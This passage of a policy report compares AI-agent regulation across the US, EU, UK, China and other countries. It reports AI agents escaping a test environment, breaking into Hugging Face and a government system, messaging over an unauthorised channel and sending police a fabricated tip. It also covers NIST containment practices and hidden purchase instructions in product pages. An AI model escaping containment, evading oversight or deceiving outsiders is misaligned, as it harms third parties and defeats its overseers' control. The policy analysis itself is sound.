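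Sellers will also try to influence agents. Writing a product page so that agents rank it highly might be ordinary marketing, while hiding an instruction to buy in the page is an attack. The bill doesn't distinguish the two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and many cases will fall in between.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill assumes agents will use a separate interface and doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, which is roughly how Perplexity's Comet works. This may be the bill's biggest gap. A provider could avoid the bill's duties by keeping its agents out of the official interface, at least until platforms learned to detect and block them.

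The Senate referred S. 5051 to its Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee, and the bill appears to have gone no further. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will then control the committee, which improves the bill's chances, though President Trump could still veto it. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican senator's objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill. Warner and two other Democrats have introduced a broader bill on managing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

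### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had carried out the break-in and more than 1,200 had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. The European Commission has since taken an interest in how OpenAI contains its models.

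Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI came forward, and cited the incident when he presented his AI bills. But the bill would not have required OpenAI to register these agents, because they weren't acting for a consumer and didn't ask to use a platform's interface. The bill's duties protect an agent's user, and Hugging Face was not using these agents. Signed requests wouldn't have helped much either, because an agent that breaks into a system has no reason to identify itself.

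Levels of autonomy do little better. A company can assign a level to an agent in testing, but the Washington researchers suggested that closed environments are one of the few places where a fully autonomous agent might be acceptable. By that reasoning, OpenAI could reasonably let its agents work without approval as long as the environment was closed, and it turned out not to be. An autonomy certificate would also have come too late, because a developer applies for one when it has an agent to offer, and the limit on these agents' action space failed at a stage when the public had no access to them.

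A rule would apply here only if it covered testing. Warner's Secure AI Development Act comes closer to doing so. It would require a secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment and create a voluntary incident-reporting system modelled on aviation's, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). OpenAI presumably believed its environment was secure, so the requirement would work only if people tried hard to find ways out before the agents found them. California already has two relevant laws from 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and AB 316 bars companies from arguing in court, as a defence, that an AI system acted autonomously.

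### Federal practices for incidents in testing

The federal response came on 16 October, when NIST, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Autonomy therefore helps determine who should follow the advice, although the agencies set no autonomy levels.

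The agencies define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on its task or the operator's means of oversight. The incident doesn't have to harm an outsider. They define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused. If the household agent took out a loan on its own initiative because the wedding trip had gone over budget, that could count as a control incident, and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. Sending the rent to a fraudster because of hidden text in an email would not count, although the family would lose money in both cases.

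The practices run from preparation to public reporting. Developers should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections and build ways to shut them down quickly. They should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the later stages. Developers should keep monitoring systems and logs out of agents' reach, and plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its boundaries. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, including actions the system refused, and have people verify the key facts. Before restarting, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

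If the incident happened during training, developers should also design the recovery so that it neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes future misbehaviour harder to detect.

The last three practices cover disclosure. Developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. Beyond any reports the law requires, the agencies invite developers to send them information on incidents and near-misses, including why the agent acted as it did. Developers should also share information with the public. The AI Agent Index found this kind of disclosure about events to be scarce. The practices apply before an agent becomes a product.

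In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices address the companies that run the tests, while the victims were outsiders. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. His company sells security services to potential victims, so he has an interest in the argument. The practices do cover outsiders to some extent, since developers should notify them and set up channels to receive their reports.

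His figures on delay are harder to rebut. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent got into a government health system, and an Anthropic model's fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. Voluntary practices can't force a company to report sooner, and a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

The agencies' advice may still gain some legal force. According to National Law Review, the advice will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, so a victim's lawyer could ask why a developer hadn't followed it. Six technology companies have also signed a White House accord with voluntary commitments on model controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct even for companies that didn't sign.

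NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Participants at the May workshop behind the plan warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can respond. That would also be a problem for any approval gate that relies on a person to notice a failure in time.

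## The European Union and the United Kingdom: duties that follow use, not autonomy

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a binding law that covers AI agents, the AI Act of 2024. A company's duties under the Act depend mostly on what its system is for, and the Act sets no levels of autonomy for agents. The United Kingdom relies on existing consumer, data protection and financial law, and its regulators hold a company responsible for its agent no matter how independently the agent works.

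The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both an agent that asks before every click and one that runs all night. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the legislature deliberately left out a category for agents so that it wouldn't have to keep updating the definition as the technology changed.

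### One agent, two uses

Suppose a company of 200 people has an agent that summarises the new files in a shared folder every midnight. Nobody approves its steps, so its user is an observer, which is the highest level of autonomy on the Washington scale. At first the folder holds reports and minutes, but in March the personnel department adds 300 CVs and edits the prompt so that the agent ranks the applicants for a vacancy. The model, tools, permissions and schedule stay the same, and so does the agent's autonomy.

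An agent's legal position changes when it is used for recruitment, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises companies to review an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, tools, data or the people it affects.

| | Summarising reports | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
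| Autonomy | Works unattended overnight | Works unattended overnight |
| Category | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Human oversight | No specific duty | The provider designs for it, and the employer assigns competent people to it |
| Technical documentation | No specific duty | A file that authorities can inspect |
| Public database | No entry | An entry before use |
| Notice | None for internal summaries | The employer tells applicants that it uses the system |

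The Act exempts some systems on the list if they do only narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting documents by type. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a system that ranks applicants by their experience almost certainly profiles them.

When the company changes the agent's purpose, it also legally becomes the agent's provider and has to write the documentation for software that somebody else built. The original maker normally has to help, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, it doesn't if it has expressly prohibited turning the agent into a high-risk system. A 200-person firm could therefore have to do the work alone because of one line in the terms of service.

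### Oversight, documentation and notice

Article 14 of the AI Act is the closest EU equivalent to graduated autonomy. Providers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their results and stop them. The oversight must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Once a system is classed as high-risk, its autonomy therefore affects the oversight required, and an agent that ranks applicants overnight needs stronger checks than one that a recruiter directs step by step.

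The Act doesn't specify how much stronger oversight must be, and it doesn't require approval of each action. The employer in the example could have a recruiter review the finished ranking each morning. Article 14 can require the provider to design a useful review screen, but it can't ensure that the recruiter reads it.

Article 11 requires technical documentation of the system's purpose, design, testing and oversight, which authorities can inspect but the public can't. The EU database is public, and its entries name the provider and describe what the system is for. They don't have to include test results, the largest gap the AI Agent Index found. According to Steptoe, a provider that claims the exemption for narrow tasks must still register, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to give.

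Article 50 applies much more widely than the high-risk rules. Anyone who provides an AI system meant to deal directly with people must make sure those people know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. If the family's household agent phones the hotel in Lisbon, the receptionist should learn that a machine is calling. If it books on the airline's website, there may be no person to inform, so Article 50 does little about agents that present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. The Act doesn't apply to private use, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so the parents have no duties under it.

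### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules through its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The dates below follow European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

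| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including notice under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans from the Omnibus; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment |
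| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

Article 14 and the duty to register the recruiting agent are therefore not yet in force. The Annex III rules were due in August 2026 but have been delayed by 16 months. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Agents get new models often, so it will matter a great deal whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

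The other uncertainty is when the standards will be ready. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the rules they cover. European Parliament Research records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one relevant standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

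### What the Commission has said about agents

The European Commission has a short answer about agents on its website but appears to have issued no detailed guidance. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that people use the term inconsistently. It concludes that agents are "not a separate category" and that the Act's existing definitions cover them, a conclusion quoted in Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act*. In an April 2026 copy of its site, the Commission described its thinking as "only preliminary", but it had set aside part of a tender for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

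In November 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition might not cover what agents do by themselves (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The Act refers to "outputs", and a bank transfer is not obviously an output in the way a recommendation is. This problem is probably manageable, because the decision to make the transfer is an output even if the transfer isn't.

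Nannini and colleagues accept that agents fit the definition but see problems in the detailed requirements. Their paper, based on the Act and draft standards as of January 2026, names four gaps. One is security, where they argue, as IMDA and NIST do, that limits on an agent's access belong outside the model. Another is oversight. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it could teach an agent to avoid checks that slow it down, but stop buttons are designed for systems that don't avoid such checks.

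Nannini and colleagues also doubt that notice works along a chain of companies. If the household agent passes the hotel search to a specialist agent, which then writes to the owner of a guesthouse, it isn't clear who has to tell the owner. The last gap is drift, because an agent with a memory may behave differently after six months. The Act treats foreseen adaptation differently from a "substantial modification", which calls for a new assessment, but nobody can tell which has happened without tracing how the agent changed. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which is close to a description of its action space.

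### Whether the law should name levels

A law based on levels of autonomy would first have to define them, and existing scales place even a simple travel-booking agent at different levels. Companies could also game the levels by adding an approval button, which would lower an agent's official autonomy even if people pressed it without looking. It would be harder for a company to hide that its product sorts job applicants. An applicant pushed to the bottom by a biased ranking also loses the job whether or not a recruiter clicked "approve".

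EU law already has what amounts to a crude autonomy threshold. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with serious effects on a person if they rest solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

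But companies can game intended use too, because the provider declares it. The maker of a general-purpose agent can write terms that forbid using it for hiring and still sell it to personnel departments that ignore those terms.

The better argument for autonomy levels concerns agents that are dangerous because they act alone, in fields missing from the high-risk list. Nannini and colleagues classify an accounting agent that reads invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. The household agent can empty the current account but does not count as high-risk. If the company lets its overnight agent email the summaries to clients, the agent's purpose barely changes, but a mistake now reaches outsiders before anyone at the company has seen it.

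Article 7 of the AI Act offers a partial remedy. It lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, and one factor the Commission must weigh is how far a system acts autonomously and whether a person can override it. But the Commission can add uses only within the areas Annex III already lists, and paying a family's bills is hard to fit into any of them.

Interface, the think tank that drew on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, would use levels to decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. Its April 2025 brief grades agents from 1 to 5 by the breadth of their functions, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and their access to outside tools. At levels 1 and 2, liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, it begins to move to the developer and to the companies that build the agent into their products. At level 5, developers and providers carry most of it because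 the user has little control left.

Courts in negligence cases ask whether someone took reasonable care to prevent a harm they could have foreseen. This is hard to judge when an agent causes the harm, because its actions are unpredictable and several companies may have been involved. Interface argues that an autonomy level would help a court see what each party could have prevented, and that developers who expect to be liable would build better approval steps, logs and emergency overrides. It also suggests insurance like the UK's for self-driving cars.

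The proposal works best where the provider removed the user's control. When Anthropic made automated approval the default in Claude Code, for example, responsibility would have moved towards Anthropic. The proposal works less well if the parents switch off every check on the household agent, because their own carelessness would raise its autonomy level and reduce their share of the blame. A court would have to consider both the agent's level and who chose it.

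### Escaped test agents and the research exemption

The AI Act's first big test with agents may involve agents that no customer has used. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems, including Hugging Face's. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

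Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market.

Some lawyers think the Act does not cover the companies' tests. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's summary, the Act exempts any research, testing or development done before a system or model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which would seem to describe an agent that has got into another company's servers. But the Act defines such testing as something a company sets out to do outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to leave it.

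Much probably depends on which models the agents ran on. A company that already sells a powerful model in Europe must manage that model's serious risks and report serious incidents, and a test doesn't obviously suspend those duties. If the model was unreleased, the companies have the stronger argument. The Act would then do little to regulate an agent during the period when, on the evidence of 2026, its developers are most likely to let it work without approval.

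### The UK regulators' five-level spectrum

British regulators have drawn up a scale of autonomy but attach no duties to it. The scale appears in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum's members are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator Ofcom. The forum published the paper on 31 March and cautions that it should not be taken as a sign of current or future policy.

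| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Tool | Only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and proposes the next one, but leaves the user to carry it out |
| Operator | Completes a limited job once the user authorises it, such as submitting an expense claim |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates longer work by itself, with approval for high-impact decisions |
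| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help |

The forum cites the Washington scale, but its own scale differs in two ways that could confuse people. The forum's level names describe the software, while the Washington names describe the user, so "collaborator" is the second-highest level on the forum's scale and the second-lowest on the Washington scale. The forum's scale also mixes autonomy with ability. Memory, initiative and self-improvement all move a system up, and the simple calculator agent that runs unsupervised all day has no natural place on it.

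In March the forum judged that most systems in practical use were assistants or operators and that collaborators were still mostly theoretical. The household agent, which would plan a trip over several weeks and stop for large payments, comes close to a collaborator. On 24 November Meta launched in the UK a personal agent called Muse, and the CMA expects similar products within months.

The paper supports approval gates and recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person before continuing. It leaves companies to set those thresholds.

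### Responsibility under existing UK law

The foresight paper is firmer on responsibility, stating that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's duty to comply with the law. The four regulators returned to the subject on 30 October in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal agents. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) summarises it as confirming that organisations remain responsible for the autonomous agents they deploy. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators also ask businesses to consider how customers give an agent permission, learn of commercial interests behind its recommendations, and can correct mistakes.

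The CMA's guidance for traders, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, compares an agent to an employee. A business is responsible for what either does, even if another company supplied the agent, and a breach of consumer law can cost it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The agent's level of autonomy therefore doesn't matter to a customer with a complaint. If an airline's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the airline can't defend itself by saying that no person made the decision. The comparison is less helpful when the agent belongs to the customer, such as when a family's own agent books the wrong week.

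Autonomy matters more in finance. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms must be able to show how much autonomy their systems have and what controls that level requires. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's agent at all. A software company may need authorisation if its agent arranges credit or makes payments, however the company describes itself.

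Regulators can also treat an increase in autonomy as a reason to reassess a product. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the forum's members set out what they expect of firms launching personal agents. According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), they want firms to meet the requirements before launch and check later changes against them. An update that reduces human oversight can alter the legal analysis even if the product's purpose stays the same. In the EU, the overnight summariser would still fall outside the high-risk rules after the same update.

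Muse shows how this has worked so far. The CMA (2026) reminded Meta and its future competitors that they must give customers clear information and fair terms, and Meta changed its consumer terms after talking to the regulator. ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) adds that Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting. The scheme gives the ICO regular information about Muse, but the statement does not promise to publish any of it, and other companies are not obliged to agree to the same.

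According to Infobae's *El regulador de datos del Reino Unido advirtió a las empresas* (2026), the ICO and CMA suggest that users check what an agent may do without approval, start with its most limited mode and find out whether a permission covers one task or lasts indefinitely. Users who do this are applying graduated autonomy themselves. Many people already seem inclined to limit agents in this way, since 66% of consumers in a survey that Lewis Silkin cites trusted AI to compare prices and 11% trusted it to place an order. The ICO plans to publish guidance for companies in spring 2027. In Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), an ICO director promises to act against companies that rush to market without meaningful user controls.

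## How these rules and ideas pass from one jurisdiction to another

Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments policy diffusion. Governments have borrowed definitions and scales for AI agents from academics, companies and international organisations, but few have copied another country's legal duties. Shared definitions and scales can save a company from having to explain the same agent differently in every country, as long as officials interpret them in the same way.

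### What counts as evidence of influence

Two governments can write similar rules without copying each other. Geopolitechs compares China's three classes of decision to Europe's discussions of "meaningful human control". Under both Warner's bill in the US Senate and IMDA's framework in Singapore, an agent should have no more authority than its user. Someone considering an agent with access to a user's bank account might arrive at that rule independently.

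A claim of influence therefore needs a citation, shared text or an official statement about the source. This test misses cases where officials borrowed without acknowledgement, and it can't show that they would have written a different rule without the source.

Shared wording shows that two documents are connected, but only dates or citations can show which one copied the other. The EU's AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the OECD's Recommendation on AI all refer to levels of autonomy when they describe AI systems, and they use nearly the same words. The OECD first adopted its Recommendation in 2019, before the other two existed, so it is the most likely source. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven frameworks relevant to agents and found that the G7's principles also build on the OECD's text. They found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic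 AI.

Osmond and Jego think a mistake has spread along with the shared phrase. In their view autonomy has no levels, because a system becomes an agent when software lets a model act, observe the result and act again in a loop. They are right that this is a change of structure. But developers still choose how often the loop stops for a person's approval, and that varies by degree, so the objection barely weakens rules about approval gates.

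### What Singapore borrowed and changed

Singapore's IMDA credits the sources it borrowed from, and none of them is another country's rule. It cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a paper by University of Washington researchers, for its degrees of human involvement. It cites the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, for the split between action space and autonomy. IMDA also adapted its description of an agent from the International AI Safety Report, and its diagram of an agent's parts draws on a guide by Anthropic.

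When IMDA condensed the five Washington roles into four, it left out the consultant. The remaining levels don't match exactly either. Suppose the family's household agent plans the Lisbon trip alone, asks a parent before every payment, and lets the parents pause it or take over. IMDA would call this collaboration, because the agent needs approval at significant steps such as payments. On the Washington scale, the parent is probably an approver, two levels above a collaborator.

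The British regulators' scale uses "collaborator" in yet another sense. A company that called its agent a collaborator on all three scales would therefore mislead some readers, even though two of the scales cite the third.

### The OECD paper and who has used it

The OECD, a policy forum of mostly high-income countries, published its paper on agentic AI on 13 February 2026. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper compares 18 sources with the OECD's existing definition of an AI system. All 18 mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data. The OECD presented the work to more than 190 experts at a workshop on agentic AI, and 16 national delegations contributed, including those of Canada, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

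The paper separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI", which generally means several coordinated agents that divide up complex work over long periods. If a legislature copied this distinction, a duty on "agentic AI" could miss the household agent if it works alone, even though that agent could still empty the current account. Osmond and Jego make a similar objection to the European Data Protection Supervisor's use of the same distinction.

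The paper also describes four levels of "action autonomy", in which the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. These resemble steps on the 1978 scale for undersea robots, but PPC Land reports no source for them, so the resemblance doesn't show that the paper drew on that scale. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, suggests that later work could produce categories by level of autonomy, but Nannini and colleagues cite the February paper as having already proposed them. Citations like this can turn a tentative suggestion into an established scheme.

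Canada is the clearest case of a government using the paper. Its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists the paper as a reference and defines agents in almost the same words, as systems that "perceive and act on their environment" to achieve specific goals. Canada's delegation contributed to the paper, so its officials may have known the text before publication. Outside government, a paper from the Chilean centre of Inria, the French computing research institute, cites the OECD's definitions (Inria, 2026).

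### Levels and disclosure in four other countries

Canada wrote its own levels of autonomy and illustrated them with the example of scheduling a meeting. At level 1 the software suggests times, and at level 2 it drafts an invitation for approval. At level 3 it books the meeting and notifies the user. At level 4 it monitors people's availability, reschedules within set limits and refers exceptions to a person.

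The levels explain the idea but don't determine which controls apply. Under the guide, Canadian departments should instead add a human check whenever an agent changes something, such as by sending a message, spending money or updating a record, unless the likely impact is low and the action is trivial to reverse. Every agent should also display a permission level, such as "draft only", and a short list of what it can and cannot do. This comes close to combining graduated autonomy with standardised disclosure, though the guide covers only the federal government's own use of agents.

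On 4 June 2026 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a standard for agents that government agencies use. Its *Agentic AI addendum* refers to a "spectrum of autonomy" but defines no numbered levels, so two agencies could judge the same agent differently. It lists three forms of oversight, in which a person approves sensitive actions beforehand, watches and can intervene, or audits a sample afterwards. A mandatory criterion requires agencies to use one of the first two, so auditing alone isn't enough. An agency can't move past early experiments until it has confirmed that its data is fit for the agent's level of autonomy. Each agent must have its own identity and limited access rights.

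Japan's voluntary AI guidelines for businesses draw their common principles partly from texts by the OECD, the EU, NIST, UNESCO, the G7 and the White House, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026). The March 2026 update defines an AI agent and advises companies to build in human judgement, limit permissions and check agents' activity logs regularly. The ministries' summary of the update contains no levels of autonomy and leaves a definition of "agentic AI" to a later year, when officials plan to consult outside literature.

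South Korea's guideline on high-impact AI explains what its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, requires of companies whose systems are used in ways that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. These companies must manage risks, explain results where technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. The duties closely resemble the EU's high-risk rules, but on this test the resemblance is not enough to show that Korea copied them.

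| Country | Who the text covers | Autonomy | Information about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal departments | Four example levels; human checks depend on the action | A permission label and a list of what the agent can do |
| Australia | Government agencies | No numbered levels; a person approves or watches | A separate identity for each agent |
| Japan | Businesses, voluntarily | No levels; human judgement where harm could be serious | General advice on transparency, and regular log checks |
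| South Korea | Businesses with high-impact AI | Human oversight depends on the use | Records of safety measures |

None of these texts gives the public a common form for comparing agents. The closest international equivalent is the OECD's voluntary reporting framework for AI developers, which began in February 2025 and grew out of the G7's Hiroshima Process, led by Japan. Japan's guidelines refer to this framework, so the idea of disclosure has also passed between countries, though only for whole organisations rather than individual agents.

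### How ideas reach other countries

Guidance can pass between jurisdictions when officials write it together. On 1 May 2026 cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the five allies' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI. Six agencies signed the same text, so there is no need to infer influence from similar wording. However, these countries have shared intelligence for decades, and agencies without that history may find it harder to agree on a text.

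**International standards bodies.** The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards that countries can adopt as their own. A draft European standard on logging has both a European and an ISO/IEC designation, so one text may serve both systems. Nannini and colleagues use an ISO/IEC scale of automation to define full autonomy. A separate European draft on risk management would make providers of high-risk systems consider how autonomous those systems are. Autonomy could thus enter EU compliance through technical standards, even though the AI Act sets no autonomy levels.

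The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) write the technical standards that browsers and websites rely on. ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests in a format that the IETF published in 2024, so an airline in any country can check the signature without its government's permission.

Companies can spread a disclosure format through shared protocols before any government has approved it. Singapore's framework, the OECD paper and Australia's addendum all name Agent2Agent, which came from Google, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. IMDA also cites newer payment and shopping protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. An Agent Card written for one country can be read in the others. But Agent2Agent's designers chose the card's fields, and they had little reason to include failed safety tests in a tool for connecting software.

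A rule in one jurisdiction can affect people in others when a company applies the same policy everywhere. Waymo responded to California's freeway ban by suspending freeway rides in other states too, so the ban affected passengers outside California's jurisdiction. Companies do this when a single policy is cheaper or safer than several, which is not always the case. Claude Code, for example, starts in a stricter mode for organisations that Anthropic has configured for US health-privacy law.

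### The Brussels effect and the AI Act

Companies may also apply one market's rules everywhere because they can't afford to lose that market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In her account, it requires a large market, capable regulators, and strict rules that protect people, such as consumers, who won't move elsewhere to avoid those rules. It must also be impractical for companies to make a separate version for each market.

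The EU has the market and the consumers to spread its rules abroad, but its regulatory capacity is less certain, since slow preparations led it to postpone its high-risk rules. Until those rules apply, companies have no binding EU high-risk duties to extend to the rest of the world. South Korea's Act took effect in January 2026, so its duties applied before the similar European ones.

The last condition is the least likely to hold for agents. A car maker that builds two engines needs two production lines, but an agent's provider can require approval for payments in France but not in Texas by changing a setting. A provider is more likely to apply a rule everywhere if the rule affects how it trains the underlying model, because training separate models is expensive.

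There is better evidence that officials elsewhere read the EU AI Act. Japan's update adds Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, as a reference for companies deciding where to concentrate their controls. Canada's guide lists Article 9, on risk management. These citations in guidance do not require Japanese companies or Canadian departments to comply with European law.

Article 50, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, is a fairer test of the Brussels effect because it already applies. The AI Agent Index checked for such notices before the requirement took effect. If researchers repeated the check and found more agents identifying themselves as AI to users in the United States as well as in Europe, that would be evidence for the effect. They would still have to rule out other causes, such as new state laws.

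### Why definitions travel more easily than duties

A Canadian official can adopt the OECD's definition by copying it into a guide. Adopting China's power to recall an agent would require a legislature to create the power, an authority to use it, and staff who can tell a faulty agent from a badly instructed one. Registration also requires someone to run the register and check its entries.

China's checks on phone agents relied on MIIT's existing power to license phones, so a country that copied only the wording of those checks would have no obvious way to enforce them. Singapore has no general authority that licenses agents before companies use them, and NIST cannot fine a company that ignores its standards.

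Duties that rely on foreign tests also require trust. If Singapore accepted a certificate from a foreign laboratory, its officials would need to know who paid the laboratory, what it tested and whether it could safely report a failure. They would also have to rely on a foreign government to discipline a careless tester. A shared definition carries much less risk, because an official who finds it unhelpful can stop using it.

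Countries also have different aims. China's filing system helps control what agents tell the public, so a government that only wanted to trace mistaken payments would have no reason to copy it.

### Rival standards

The United States and China both want influence over international rules. The United States prefers industry-led standards, so companies do much of the drafting and NIST supplies research and guidance. China's Opinions call for active participation in international standards, but China is also promoting its own protocol and plans to make its identity codes mandatory.

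Companies can agree on a protocol quickly and test it in real products, but they may leave out information that would embarrass them. A government can require that information, but it can also use a compulsory national standard to favour domestic firms. A foreign company whose agents already have Agent Cards would still need Chinese identity codes.

The two systems overlap in part. According to Geopolitechs, Huawei and Lenovo have joined an industry body under the open-source Linux Foundation that works on protocols for agents' identity and permissions and plans to cooperate with W3C and the IETF. Huawei has also signed China's voluntary convention on agents. Geopolitechs warns that incompatible systems could split the internet for agents, and suggests that the two countries could at least agree on safety protocols, logs, permissions and risk controls.

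Software could handle some of the differences between jurisdictions. A gateway might convert an Agent Card into the Chinese description format, since both state what an agent can do. But a Chinese issuer would still have to accept the foreign company, because software could not supply the authority behind an identity code.

### One agent in four markets

Suppose a software company in Singapore wants to sell the household agent there and in China, the EU and the United States. In China, a phone maker will preinstall it. This example leaves out payment licences, which are a separate matter.

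| Document | Where the company can reuse it | What it must redo or add |
|---|---|---|
| Description of tools, permissions and approval points | All four markets, in translation | China: consent from the developers of the apps that the agent operates |
| Risk assessment | All four, as a starting point | EU: data-protection analysis; China: assessment of fraud risks |
| Tests of the whole agent | Singapore, the EU and the US, if the agent is the same | China: new tests if the model changes; everywhere: tests of local languages and payment systems |
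| Notice that the user is dealing with an AI | All four, in translation | EU: a check that the notice satisfies Article 50 |
| Agent Card and signing key | Singapore, the EU and the US | China: an identity code under the national standards |
| Registration | None | China: registration with the local cyberspace office; US: registration with the FTC if Congress passes a bill like Warner's |

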